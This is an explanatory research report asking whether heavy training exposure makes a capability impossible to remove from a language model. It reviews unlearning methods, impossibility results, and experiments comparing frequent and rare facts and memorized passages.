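# Does heavy reinforcement during training make a capability impossible to remove cleanly?

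## What the claim says and how removal is tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining the model from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Since around 2016, technical experts and policymakers have looked to it as a way to honor the European "right to be forgotten" (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). People now also hope to use it to remove copyrighted books, images of film characters and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

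One claim is that heavy reinforcement during training makes a capability impossible to remove cleanly. A famous fact, or the ability to do arithmetic, would be stored so widely in the network that nobody could remove it without damaging other knowledge or abilities, or keep it from coming back. "Reinforcement" here means any repeated strengthening by training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its outputs.

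### How training stores things

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers: some millions of them in small research models, hundreds of billions or more in large commercial ones. For each training example, the training program computes the loss, which is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it nudges all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, writes one such step, simplified to one example at a time, as

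θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − (1 − wᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ₋₁)

where θ is the whole list of weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient. The number wᵢ is a switch: 0 trains on the example as usual, 1 skips it.

The formula shows why nobody can simply subtract an example afterwards. The nudge from example i depends on θᵢ₋₁, which every earlier example has helped to shape, and every later nudge depends on the result. Unlike a database record, a training example is not stored at a specific address. The nudges also shrink as the model learns. Once it predicts a sentence with near certainty, the gradient on that sentence is close to zero, and further copies hardly change the weights. The strength of storage therefore need not rise in proportion to exposure.

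Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of two alternating types of layer. Between layers, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, its internal representation of that token in context. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, in "Marie Curie was born in", attention can carry information about the name to the last token. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers pass each token's list separately through thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern and adds something to the list when it is active. All text goes through the same layers, so gradient descent mixes every source into one shared set of weights, as *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes.

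### The chain of links

The claim's first step is that a model stores a capability more strongly when it gets more exposure to it in training, or when the capability is more central. The second step is that a more strongly stored capability is spread across more weights, or sits in weights that other capabilities use. The third is that removing it from those weights either damages the other capabilities or does not last.

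Any of these links could fail while the others hold. For example, a model might reproduce a slogan reliably but store it in only a handful of neurons. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that frequent facts were harder to remove than rare ones. This fits the claim but settles little about how widely the facts are stored. Even without wide storage, a well-learned answer might need longer unlearning before it stops appearing, and the longer unlearning might do more harm to the model.

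Frequency is also distinct from centrality. A copyright notice may occur millions of times in web text but help the model predict only further copies of that notice. Closing an open bracket makes up a small share of all predictions but is useful in prose, computer code, mathematics and reference lists. Central skills tend to get a lot of practice, so observations of ordinary models will often confound the two, and separating them requires a designed experiment.

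"Distributed" and "entangled" are also easy to confuse. Knowledge is distributed if it is stored across many weights, and entangled if other knowledge depends on the same ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models to separate the two properties. They divided invented personal profiles into six groups and let each group's text update only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Each group's facts could therefore spread over a very large number of weights without sharing them with another group's profiles, although ordinary text still updated all the weights. The reverse also occurs. Boglioni and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which attribution methods singled out a small set of neurons for a memorized passage, but other memorized passages largely used the same neurons. The risk of collateral damage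 comes from entanglement, while wide storage by itself mostly increases the number of weights that removal has to change.

### Removing a source and removing a piece of knowledge

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove one article that names the capital of France. A model retrained without the article would still be able to name the capital, because many other documents state it, so a faithful removal of the article would leave that ability unchanged. Removing the fact itself would require the developer to counteract the influence of all those documents.

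Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. "Untraining" aims for the model that would have resulted from leaving out only the forget set, while "unlearning" aims for the one that would have resulted from leaving out every example of the concept, whether or not it is in the forget set. If the examples in the forget set had little influence on the model's predictions about themselves or other examples, untraining should leave the model unchanged, but unlearning may require a large change. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction but want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data. This report's usage is closer to that of Triantafillou and colleagues because the claim is about capabilities.

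Ghosal and colleagues compared a model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles with one retrained without certain target articles, to see what happened to the facts in those articles. The retrained model kept the facts that other articles repeat. It also kept some facts that only the missing article had stated, apparently because it could infer them from related material, and lost the rest.

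Removing a single source's influence therefore takes less work when many other sources state the same fact, while removing the fact itself takes more. Much research does not clearly separate these two tasks. *DUSK* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for assuming that forget and retain sets share no knowledge, when the same information often appears in both in different words.

Removing knowledge also requires deciding which related facts count as part of it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop agreeing that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), if the forget set leaves out text that the model has memorized, that knowledge stays, while any included text that the model never saw causes most of the damage to retained knowledge and contributes little to the forgetting.

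### The basic methods

Most methods that work by further training minimize a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the coefficient λ sets how much it counts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional third term that penalizes moving far from the model's original weights. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

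Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. It has no built-in stopping point, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) notes that without constraints it ends in collapse of the whole model. Gradient difference adds the retain loss to counter this, but the two gradients conflict and the balance between them is fragile. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for training on human preferences and treats the unwanted answers as ones people disliked. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) explains that NPO uses the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which fades once an answer is much less likely than it was in the original model. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

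Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal representations of forget text toward a random direction and tries to keep those of retain text unchanged.

Other methods edit the weights directly. With task vectors, the developer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original. Pruning zeroes the weights or neurons that seem to carry the capability, so it depends on localization. Gradient masking has to start during training. In the version from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), examples labeled as forget data update only a reserved set of attention heads and MLP units, which the developer later sets to zero.

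Researchers disagree about which of these methods remove anything. *SoK* (2025), a survey, treats gradient ascent as the typical method intended for removal. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, in which the model stops producing the text but the influence of the training may remain. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it removes anything, so this has to be tested.

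### Four tests of clean removal

Boglioni and colleagues list four requirements for unlearning: the unwanted answers disappear, they also disappear for reworded questions, other answers stay the same, and the process takes less compute than retraining. A model whose knowledge is only hidden could meet all four, so clean removal needs a stricter standard that also covers relearning. Removal is clean if the knowledge is gone in every question format; collateral damage is small, even to adjacent knowledge; relearning is as slow as in a retrained model; and the process takes far less compute than retraining.

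The requirement about formats exists because models often fail one kind of question but pass another. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, then taught them to reply "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. The models still scored at least 98% when asked to continue the biographies instead. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold.

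Collateral damage is easy to miss when a study reports only an average over general text. When the goal is to remove biology, the most informative results are in related subjects, so Shilov and colleagues scored medicine, chemistry and environmental science separately. If a model retrained without the forget data would also be worse at medicine than the original, part of the loss comes from excluding that data, and the editing method is responsible only for the rest.

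Any capable model can learn biology, so a relearning test has to check whether a treated model learns it faster than a model trained without it. Shilov and colleagues gave several models of 254 million weights further training on biology text and counted the tokens each needed to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one trained without the neighboring subjects as well needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million, so most of what it takes to know biology had evidently survived the treatment.

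If removal methods were not also judged by how much computation they use, retraining would be the best method by definition. *FAME* (2025) cites a result of Yao and colleagues that unlearning can take less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that retraining does. A method could therefore use far more computation than today's unlearning methods and still use much less than retraining.

### Three senses of "impossible"

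In its weakest form, the claim is that present methods cannot cleanly remove a heavily reinforced capability. Experiments can support this directly, but a better method could soon overturn it.

A stronger reading is that no edit made after training could work. This requires a proof, because failed experiments cannot establish it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves it for editors that receive only the trained model and the forget set. The simplest case is a learner that returns the leftmost positive point on a line. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the model "3". If the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The editor receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer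 is right.

Radić and colleagues stress that the result depends on the learner. It would not apply to a learner that stored its whole training set inside the model, or to an editor with access to the retained data. The result also fits the claim poorly, because the obstacle it identifies is information that training discarded, while the claim is about knowledge that training stored too well.

Gunn proves more broadly that even an editing method that may see all the data cannot come with a guarantee for every training algorithm unless it essentially retrains the model. Such a guarantee would have to cover a contrived algorithm that outputs a blank model whenever one particular example is present. The method would have to reach essentially the same result from the blank model as from a real one, so it could make no real use of the trained model. The proof leaves open a method whose guarantee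 relies on how a particular network was trained. In the same paper, Gunn shows that extra computation during training can make it possible to predict, with little computation, how a model would have behaved without a few given examples. That result rests on an assumption about the stability of training, which Gunn checked on a very small model.

The strongest reading of the claim is that no method can remove the capability, even retraining from scratch. For a data source this is false, since the developer can always retrain without it. For a fact it is also false in principle, provided someone can find every document that states or implies it. But some capabilities don't come from an identifiable set of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in image models, which may arise from many different training examples, and they exclude such capabilities from their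 definition. Grammar seems to be the equivalent for language. To train a model without it, a developer would have to discard nearly all text, and the model would lose nearly all its other capabilities too. If any capability is impossible to remove, it is one like these, and the reason would be how much else depends on it more than how often it appeared in training.

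## Frequent facts and rare facts under the same removal methods

Facts are the simplest capabilities for testing the claim's first step. Researchers can count or estimate how often a fact occurs in the training data, apply the same removal method to common and rare facts, and compare what remains. In the best-controlled of these experiments, frequent facts were harder to remove. Other experiments gave mixed results, and in some, popular facts disappeared faster than obscure ones.

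### Invented people, some described ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues trained four small GPT-2-style language models, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography stated six facts, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. One sixth of the people, the high-count group, had ten times as many biographies in the training data as another sixth, the low-count group. Half of the people also had question-and-answer pairs in the training data, which taught the models how to answer questions. The high-count and low-count groups had none, so a correct answer about them had to come from the biographies.

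After 100 passes through the data, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and correctly answered about 80% of the questions about people in either group. They had learned the high-count facts sooner, but by the time removal began they knew both kinds almost equally well, which is unusual in this literature.

The researchers then trained the models against the correct answers to questions about one group, one type of fact at a time, using questions about the retained half as the retain set and no biographies. In the smallest model, gradient ascent on employers pushed the score on questions below 20% for both groups at a similar pace. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and had it fill in the employer, the high-count group ended about 20 points above the low-count group. SimNPO produced a similar gap. Frequency therefore made little difference to how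 fast the models lost the trained-against answers, but it did affect how far the forgetting carried over to the biographies.

Training the models to reply "I don't know" was the exception. It left biography completion almost intact for both groups, so it could not show an effect of frequency on removal. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized a reply they had never seen before.

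The gap between the groups appeared at every model size. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to questions, which Krishnan and colleagues take as a sign that complete removal gets harder with scale. But for the two larger models, they used less than half the learning rate (the size of each training step) and gave more weight to the retain loss, so gentler removal could explain part of the difference.

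The design also does not separate the effect of frequency from that of varied wording. A low-count person had one biography, repeated on every training pass, while a high-count person had about ten, each worded differently. Varied wording alone may make a fact easier to retrieve with a new prompt.

### Counting facts in a real training corpus

The second half of the same study used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose training text is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two names in a fact occur within 200 tokens of each other. "China" and "Beijing" occur together nearly 28 million times, compared with about 44,000 times for "Aruba" and "Oranjestad". The researchers divided each of three sets of facts (capitals, book authors, and assorted questions from Wikipedia) into groups with low, medium and high counts. They then removed either the low or the high group, using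 the medium group as the retain set. The median fact in the high group was 170 to 820 times as frequent as the median fact in the low group, depending on the set.

Each fact was tested by asking the question in different words, and by showing the model the question with its correct answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". At an equal loss of general performance, scores on the reworded questions usually fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where frequent facts did score lower on the reworded questions, their true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above. Rare facts ended with lower scores on both tests in every experiment.

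This comparison is fairer at an equal loss of general performance than at equal settings, because a method that barely changes the model will leave any fact in place. The true-or-false result shows that the model could still recognize an answer it no longer gave. But recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, so the 99% may overstate how much of the fact was still usable.

The counts are imperfect. *Othello* is among the low-count books because Shakespeare's name occurs near the full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", only 128 times. The same fact must appear far more often in the training data under the short title. Such errors put well-known facts in the rare group, which would tend to shrink the measured gap, so the real effect may be larger than reported.

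OLMo was also difficult to work with. While Krishnan and colleagues were searching for workable settings, the model collapsed more often than it forgot the facts they were trying to remove.

### Popular and obscure subjects on Wikipedia

The training data of most models is not public, so other researchers estimate exposure from popularity. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UNLamb from 11,600 questions, ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on all the questions, then used four methods to remove either the most popular 10% or the most obscure 10%. Besides the forget set and the retain set, they scored two groups of retained questions, those with the same subject as a removed question and those with the same answer.

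The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The score is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains. Clean removal would lower the scores in the forget column and leave those in the other three near 1.

| Method | Facts removed | Forget set | Same subject | Same answer | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rare | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
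| None | Popular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | Rare | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | Popular | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | Rare | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient difference | Popular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NPO | Rare | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NPO | Popular | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RMU | Rare | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
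| RMU | Popular | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones, and that removing them is more likely to damage other knowledge. The table only partly supports this. Gradient difference and RMU removed less from the popular set than from the rare set, but gradient ascent and NPO removed far more from it and did more damage to other knowledge.

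Dividing the drop on the retain set by the drop on the forget set gives a rough way to compare runs that forgot different amounts. With gradient ascent, this ratio was about 0.36 for rare facts and 0.72 for popular ones. With NPO, the ratios were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.27. The comparison is rough because damage may speed up as a run goes on, and the runs on popular facts had gone further.

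A second set of runs, on 15% of the questions and at several learning rates, allows a more closely matched comparison. NPO brought the rare facts down to 0.05 and left the retain set at 0.19. At a lower learning rate, it brought the popular facts down to 0.06 and left the retain set at 0.22. Both runs damaged the retain set severely and to a similar degree. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that popular facts consistently require more aggressive settings.

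The results for Google's Gemma 7B fit the claim better. Gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Targeting the popular facts left the retain-set score unchanged, so they were hard to remove even though there was no sign that other knowledge depended on them. RMU was the only method that lowered the popular-fact score much, to 0.74, but it also cut the retain-set score from 0.50 to 0.32.

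The collateral damage on Llama was mostly to questions of the same kind. The score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, started at 0.670 and never fell below 0.649, and whether the removed facts were popular or rare made little difference. Borisiuk and colleagues also report that the popularity gap grows with model size. But their models of 1 and 3 billion weights scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts even after fine-tuning, so the comparison across sizes is weak because there was little to remove.

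The same problem affects the 8-billion-weight model in a less obvious way. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.05 on the most obscure 15%. Nearly all of its later score on the rare facts therefore came from a short fine-tuning run just before the removal, while about half of its score on the popular facts predated that run. The experiment therefore tests the effect of when a fact was learned as much as the effect of how popular it is.

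### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The same group separated these two factors in a second paper, *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026). They started from 57,000 facts and kept the 28,600 that Llama 3.1 8B could already recall. They called the resulting benchmark DUET (DUAL in an earlier version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*). They measured a fact's popularity by how many Wikipedia pages, across languages, exist for the two things it connects. In the main experiment, they removed the most or least popular 5% of facts about cities, 482 in each case, both from the pretrained model (the model as released) and from a copy that had been trained further on the whole benchmark.

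In the pretrained model, popular facts were harder to remove than rare ones. Three methods lowered the score on rare facts from 0.69 to between 0.45 and 0.48 but raised the score on popular facts from 0.77 to about 0.92. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the rise as unintended relearning. But on their second measure, in which another language model graded the answers for correctness, the score fell from 0.92 to about 0.80 for popular facts and from 0.58 to about 0.36 for rare ones. So the answers to popular questions probably came to match the expected wording more closely while becoming less often right. The correctness score still fell only about half as much for popular facts as for rare ones.

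In the fine-tuned copy, the order reversed. Popular facts fell from 0.94 to between 0.21 and 0.36, a drop the graded measure also showed, while rare facts fell from 0.99 to between 0.35 and 0.76. Removing popular facts also did more damage to the retain set, which dropped from 0.99 to between 0.73 and 0.85, compared with 0.93 or higher when rare facts were the target. Gradient ascent and NPO had a similar effect on Llama in UNLamb, where every model was fine-tuned first.

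Even this pattern does not always hold. In the fine-tuned Llama, a self-distillation method, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, lowered scores on popular facts only to 0.87 and on rare facts to 0.65, while the retain set barely changed. In the pretrained Gemma, gradient ascent lowered popular facts from 0.70 to 0.03 and left rare ones at 0.27. In the fine-tuned Gemma, gradient difference and NPO left popular facts above 0.95 while rare ones fell to about 0.3. Gradient ascent on the same model lowered popular facts to zero and the retain set from 0.92 to 0.32.

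Popularity affected removal in nearly all of these settings, but whether it made facts easier or harder to remove depended on the model, the method and the last stage of training. A light round of fine-tuning could make frequent facts the easier ones to remove, which would be odd if they had been hard to remove because pretraining stored them so widely.

### Why a well-learned fact might resist and then collapse

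One possible explanation needs no assumption about where a fact is stored. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If z is the logit of the correct token and p its probability, the training loss is ℓ = −log p, and its slope with respect to that logit is

∂ℓ/∂z = −(1 − p)

The slopes for the wrong tokens also add up to 1 − p, and the loss affects the weights only through the logits, so gradient ascent starts with a push proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.5 for a fact to which the model assigns probability p = 0.5, and 0.001 for one at p = 0.999, which makes the starting push 500 times weaker. As p falls, the factor grows toward 1.

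A simplified case shows how uneven the course of forgetting can be. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, and that gradient ascent moves their logits directly. Let m be the lead of the correct logit over the wrong one. It shrinks at the rate

dm/dt = −2(1 − p) = −2 / (1 + eᵐ)

In the solution to this equation, p takes about 502 units of time to fall from 0.999 to 0.5, then about 4 more to reach 0.001. A fact that starts at p = 0.9 reaches 0.5 in about 5 units. Scores based on written answers make the drop look even sharper, because the model keeps giving the correct answer until another token becomes more likely.

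This could produce both of the failures in the experiments. A short run leaves the well-learned facts intact. In a run long enough to weaken them, the model loses the less certain facts in the forget set much earlier, but gradient ascent continues on those facts at nearly full strength, changing weights that other knowledge uses. The retain loss offers little protection at first, because facts the model knows well produce almost no gradient until the damage has begun.

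NPO's push starts as weak as gradient ascent's, because its fading weight equals 1 at the outset. For a fact that starts near p = 1, and with the setting Borisiuk and colleagues chose for UNLamb, the push peaks at p ≈ 0.4, at about a third of gradient ascent's maximum, and then fades. That may be why NPO left the retain set at 0.83 in the table above, while gradient ascent left it at 0.41.

Some of the DUET runs do show little change at lower learning rates and then a sharp drop. In a fully fine-tuned Llama model, the score for popular facts after NPO was 0.998 at a learning rate of 0.000005, 0.997 at 0.00002, and 0.21 at 0.00004.

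The argument is weaker when the optimizer is Adam or a variant of it, as is common in language-model training. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If every fact in the forget set starts at p = 0.999, all the gradients are small, the division mostly compensates for this, and forgetting starts at nearly normal speed. But Adam rescales the total gradient of a batch, not the gradient of each example, so a fact at 0.999 still has very little effect on the update if it shares the batch with facts at 0.5, or if the retain loss contributes much larger gradients.

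The slow start should therefore matter most for mixed forget sets and for methods with a retain loss. UNLamb's results on Llama fit this. Gradient ascent alone lowered the score on popular facts to 0.19, while gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, left it at 1.00. DUET's results on the fine-tuned Llama do not fit, because the two methods ended at 0.21 and 0.22.

None of these studies tested the explanation. A direct test would match frequent and rare facts on their starting probability and see whether frequency still made a difference. Matching them on correct answers is not enough, since a model that answers correctly may give the answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.9999. The closest measurement comes from DUET, where Borisiuk and colleagues tracked the correct token's rank among all possible tokens. In the pretrained Llama, gradient ascent moved the average rank from about 9th to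 230th for rare facts, and from 34th to 42nd for popular ones. Popular facts were evidently harder to remove there, but the ranks do not show why. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a difficulty score for single examples based on a similar intuition, that a small change marks an example as part of the model's "long-term memory" and harder to unlearn.

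The slow start explains the best-controlled experiment, by Krishnan and colleagues, least well. Scores on the questions fell at a similar pace for both groups, and the difference showed up only in the biographies. The size of the lead m may explain this better. A correct token at p = 0.999 leads its rival by 6.9, and one at p = 0.9 leads by 2.2. If training against the questions also lowers that lead by 3 in the biographies, the first token drops to p = 0.98 and remains more likely than its rival, while the second drops to p = 0.31 and becomes less likely. More exposure would then protect a fact even if the same few weights stored it.

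*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes methods as either recoverable or too destructive, but it blames the destruction on penalizing every token in the forget text, including common words that the model needs everywhere. This explanation doesn't depend on how well the model knows a fact. It is plausible for long passages but explains less about the experiments here, in which the answers are mostly names and dates. Krishnan and colleagues applied the forget loss only to the answers and added ordinary training on the wording of the questions. This made removal more stable, but OLMo still collapsed often.

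### Adjusting the pressure to each example

If uniform pressure is the problem, a method could adjust the pressure during unlearning. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "saturation" for one way of doing this, which gives more weight to forget data that has not yet been sufficiently unlearned.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, developed a method along these lines for image classifiers. It was meant for uneven deletion requests, such as those of a shopper whose history is concentrated in a few categories. They built forget sets with many images from some classes and few from others, and compared the results with retrained models. Existing methods typically forgot too little from the classes with many deleted images and too much from those with few. Overall, one existing method, SalUn, forgot slightly too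 much with a balanced forget set, leaving 57% accuracy on the forgotten images where a retrained model had 59%. With the most uneven set it forgot too little, leaving 4.8% where the retrained model had 1.8%.

FaLW multiplies the forget loss on each image by a weight:

w = 1 + sign(s) · tanh(|s|)^(1/B), where s = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the model's current probability for the correct class, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability for images of the same class that the model has never seen. The exponent contains a factor B, which makes the weight react faster for classes with few deleted images. While the model is more confident about a forgotten image than about unseen ones, the weight lies between 1 and 2. Once the model is less confident about the forgotten image, the weight drops toward 0 and the pressure to forget it stops. In the most uneven case, FaLW left 3.0%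 accuracy on the forgotten images, which was closer to the retrained model's accuracy than SalUn's result was. The classes with few deleted images still ended 13 points below the retrained model, compared with 19 points when Yu and colleagues left out B.

This evidence bears only indirectly on frequent facts, because the experiments varied how much of each class people asked to delete, not how often the network had seen it. The weight also never exceeds 2, so it could do little about a start that is 500 times too weak. The method's stopping point is more useful, and gradient ascent lacks one. A rule that compares each example with unseen ones would stop the removal when the model treats that example like something it never learned. To apply this rule to facts, a developer would need comparable facts that the model has not seen. Those are much harder to find for the capital of France than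 unseen photographs comparable to one of a bus.

### Other differences between popular and rare facts

Models read popular facts more often than rare ones, and usually score higher on them before removal begins. In UNLamb, Gemma started at 0.91 on popular facts and 0.46 on rare ones, so it may have learned the rare facts only weakly. Fine-tuning can even out the scores, as it did for Llama, but then the model has learned the two groups at different times.

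Popular subjects also have more related facts that removal can damage. A model knows hundreds of things about France and perhaps two about a faint pulsar. In UNLamb, NPO lowered the score on other facts about the same subject to 0.77 for popular subjects and 0.95 for rare ones. This would happen even if frequency had no effect on how a single fact is stored, because related facts tend to share weights. The problem doesn't arise with the invented people in Krishnan and colleagues' study, because each had the same six facts and no connection to anything outside the data.

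The measures of popularity are also rough. Page views count how many people look up a subject, not how often texts state a given fact about it. A famous singer's birthplace may appear much less often in training data than the singer's name.

These problems weaken the two Wikipedia-based studies more than the one by Krishnan and colleagues. Their two experiments support only the conclusion that, under the same method and effort, a frequent fact is more likely than a rare one to survive in some form. They do not show how the difficulty of removal grows with exposure, because each compared only two levels. They also relied on short runs of a few gradient-based methods, so a longer run or a different kind of method might close the gap.

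Frequent facts can still be removed. In UNLamb's harshest runs, gradient ascent reduced the scores on both popular and rare facts to 0.00. The retain set also fell to 0.00 each time, so the removal was not selective.

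## Identical copies, paraphrases and the reuse of general language ability

The biography experiment by Krishnan and colleagues did not separate the number of exposures from the variety of wording. Other experiments vary them more deliberately, and their results suggest that a model learns different things from identical copies than from paraphrases.

### When repetition leads to memorization

A model may memorize little of a text even after training on many copies of it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite informal emails, and in some training examples the correct reply ended with an invented four-digit code. If the email in the prompt also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could hardly recall it once it was removed from the prompt, even after extensive repetition. If the researchers blanked out the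 code in the prompt, so that the model had to produce it from the sender's name and the rest of the email, a few repetitions could be enough for the model to memorize it. The small gradients on well-predicted text would explain the difference, since a model that can copy the code already predicts it with near certainty.

The surrounding data also mattered. When every code appeared twice, the codes left no measurable trace in the model Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers mixed in codes that appeared up to 64 times, those that appeared twice became detectable, and the model could reproduce many of those that appeared four times.

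Memorization during pretraining also depends on the size of the corpus and on when a text appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted chosen texts up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorized less. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model has stored a text.

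### How much of a recitation is memory

Verbatim memorization seems to be the most obvious result of training on identical copies. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined how much of a recited passage a model has stored in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Starting from the same version, they continued training twice on the same data, except that in one run they replaced some of the data at regular intervals with passages published after the original data was collected. The other run produced a control model, which approximates the first model had it not been trained on those passages.

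The researchers first studied the trigger, meaning the prompt that sets off a recitation. They replaced the model's internal representation of one trigger token at one layer with a representation from unrelated text. If this changed the next recited token, that token depended on the trigger. Only some of the recited tokens depended on it, and their share fell as the recitation went on. Others depended on nearby words in the passage, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one.

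This result alone does not prove that the model predicts the other tokens in the ordinary way, because one memorized phrase can also cue the next. The control model provides better evidence. In the experiment with 160-million-weight models, it correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the recited passages, although it had not been trained on those passages. Some of the passages were shuffled tokens, so the share for natural text was probably higher.

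For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal representations from the model that had read the passages into the control model. They compared three success rates for each layer's MLP, and likewise for its attention. The first, p_out, is how often the control model produced the memorized token when it received that component's output. The second, p_in, is how often it did so when it received only the input and computed the output with its own weights. The third, p_none, is the rate when it received neither. The ratio

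R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

measures how much of the component's effect comes from weights that never trained on the passage. It was above 50% in most layers. In a few early layers it was around 30%, and those probably hold more of the information specific to the passage. The method has limits, since the copied representations got the control model to produce one or two memorized tokens but no longer stretches.

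The attention weights, in particular, needed to change little for the model to memorize a passage. When the researchers froze these weights and inserted a passage once every 10,000 examples, the model still recited 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it recited with all weights trainable. At one insertion every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen attention weights failed to memorize the passages. Frequent repetition can thus make up for restricting which weights may change.

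Larger models also complete text they have never read. Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, report that OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings of passages in its training data. The passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights seemed to have memorized after very few exposures had a similar explanation. Huang and colleagues sorted these passages by hand and found that 54% followed a template whose variable part was usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts. Most of the rest were number sequences or other regular patterns.

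A model retrained without a passage would still get some of it right, so a removal method should not aim for a score of zero on it. A method that pushes the score below the retrained model's is removing general language ability.

Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is so intertwined with general language ability that removing the memorized text without damage will be very difficult. But reuse of that ability does not make clean removal impossible. Their control model had the same general training without the passages, so at least one set of weights would count as a clean result. Finding such weights is difficult because a developer who receives a removal request has no control model to copy from, and the recited text gives little indication of which part of each weight came from the passage.

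### Unlearning one prompt at a time

The same study tested three removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 125 million weights. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each memorized passage as a prompt and trained it not to produce the next 50. They then altered the prompt by changing where it started or stopped, or by replacing words with similar ones.

After gradient ascent, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens when given the original prompt, 35 when the researchers moved the ends of the prompt, and 31 when they replaced words in it. The results were nearly the same when gradient ascent could change only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. With these two methods, the model could recite 22% of passages in full from the original prompt and 56% from altered ones. Pruning 0.1% of the neurons worked better, with averages of 4, 14 and 11 tokens for the same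 three kinds of prompt, but the pruned model often answered altered prompts with repetitive nonsense.

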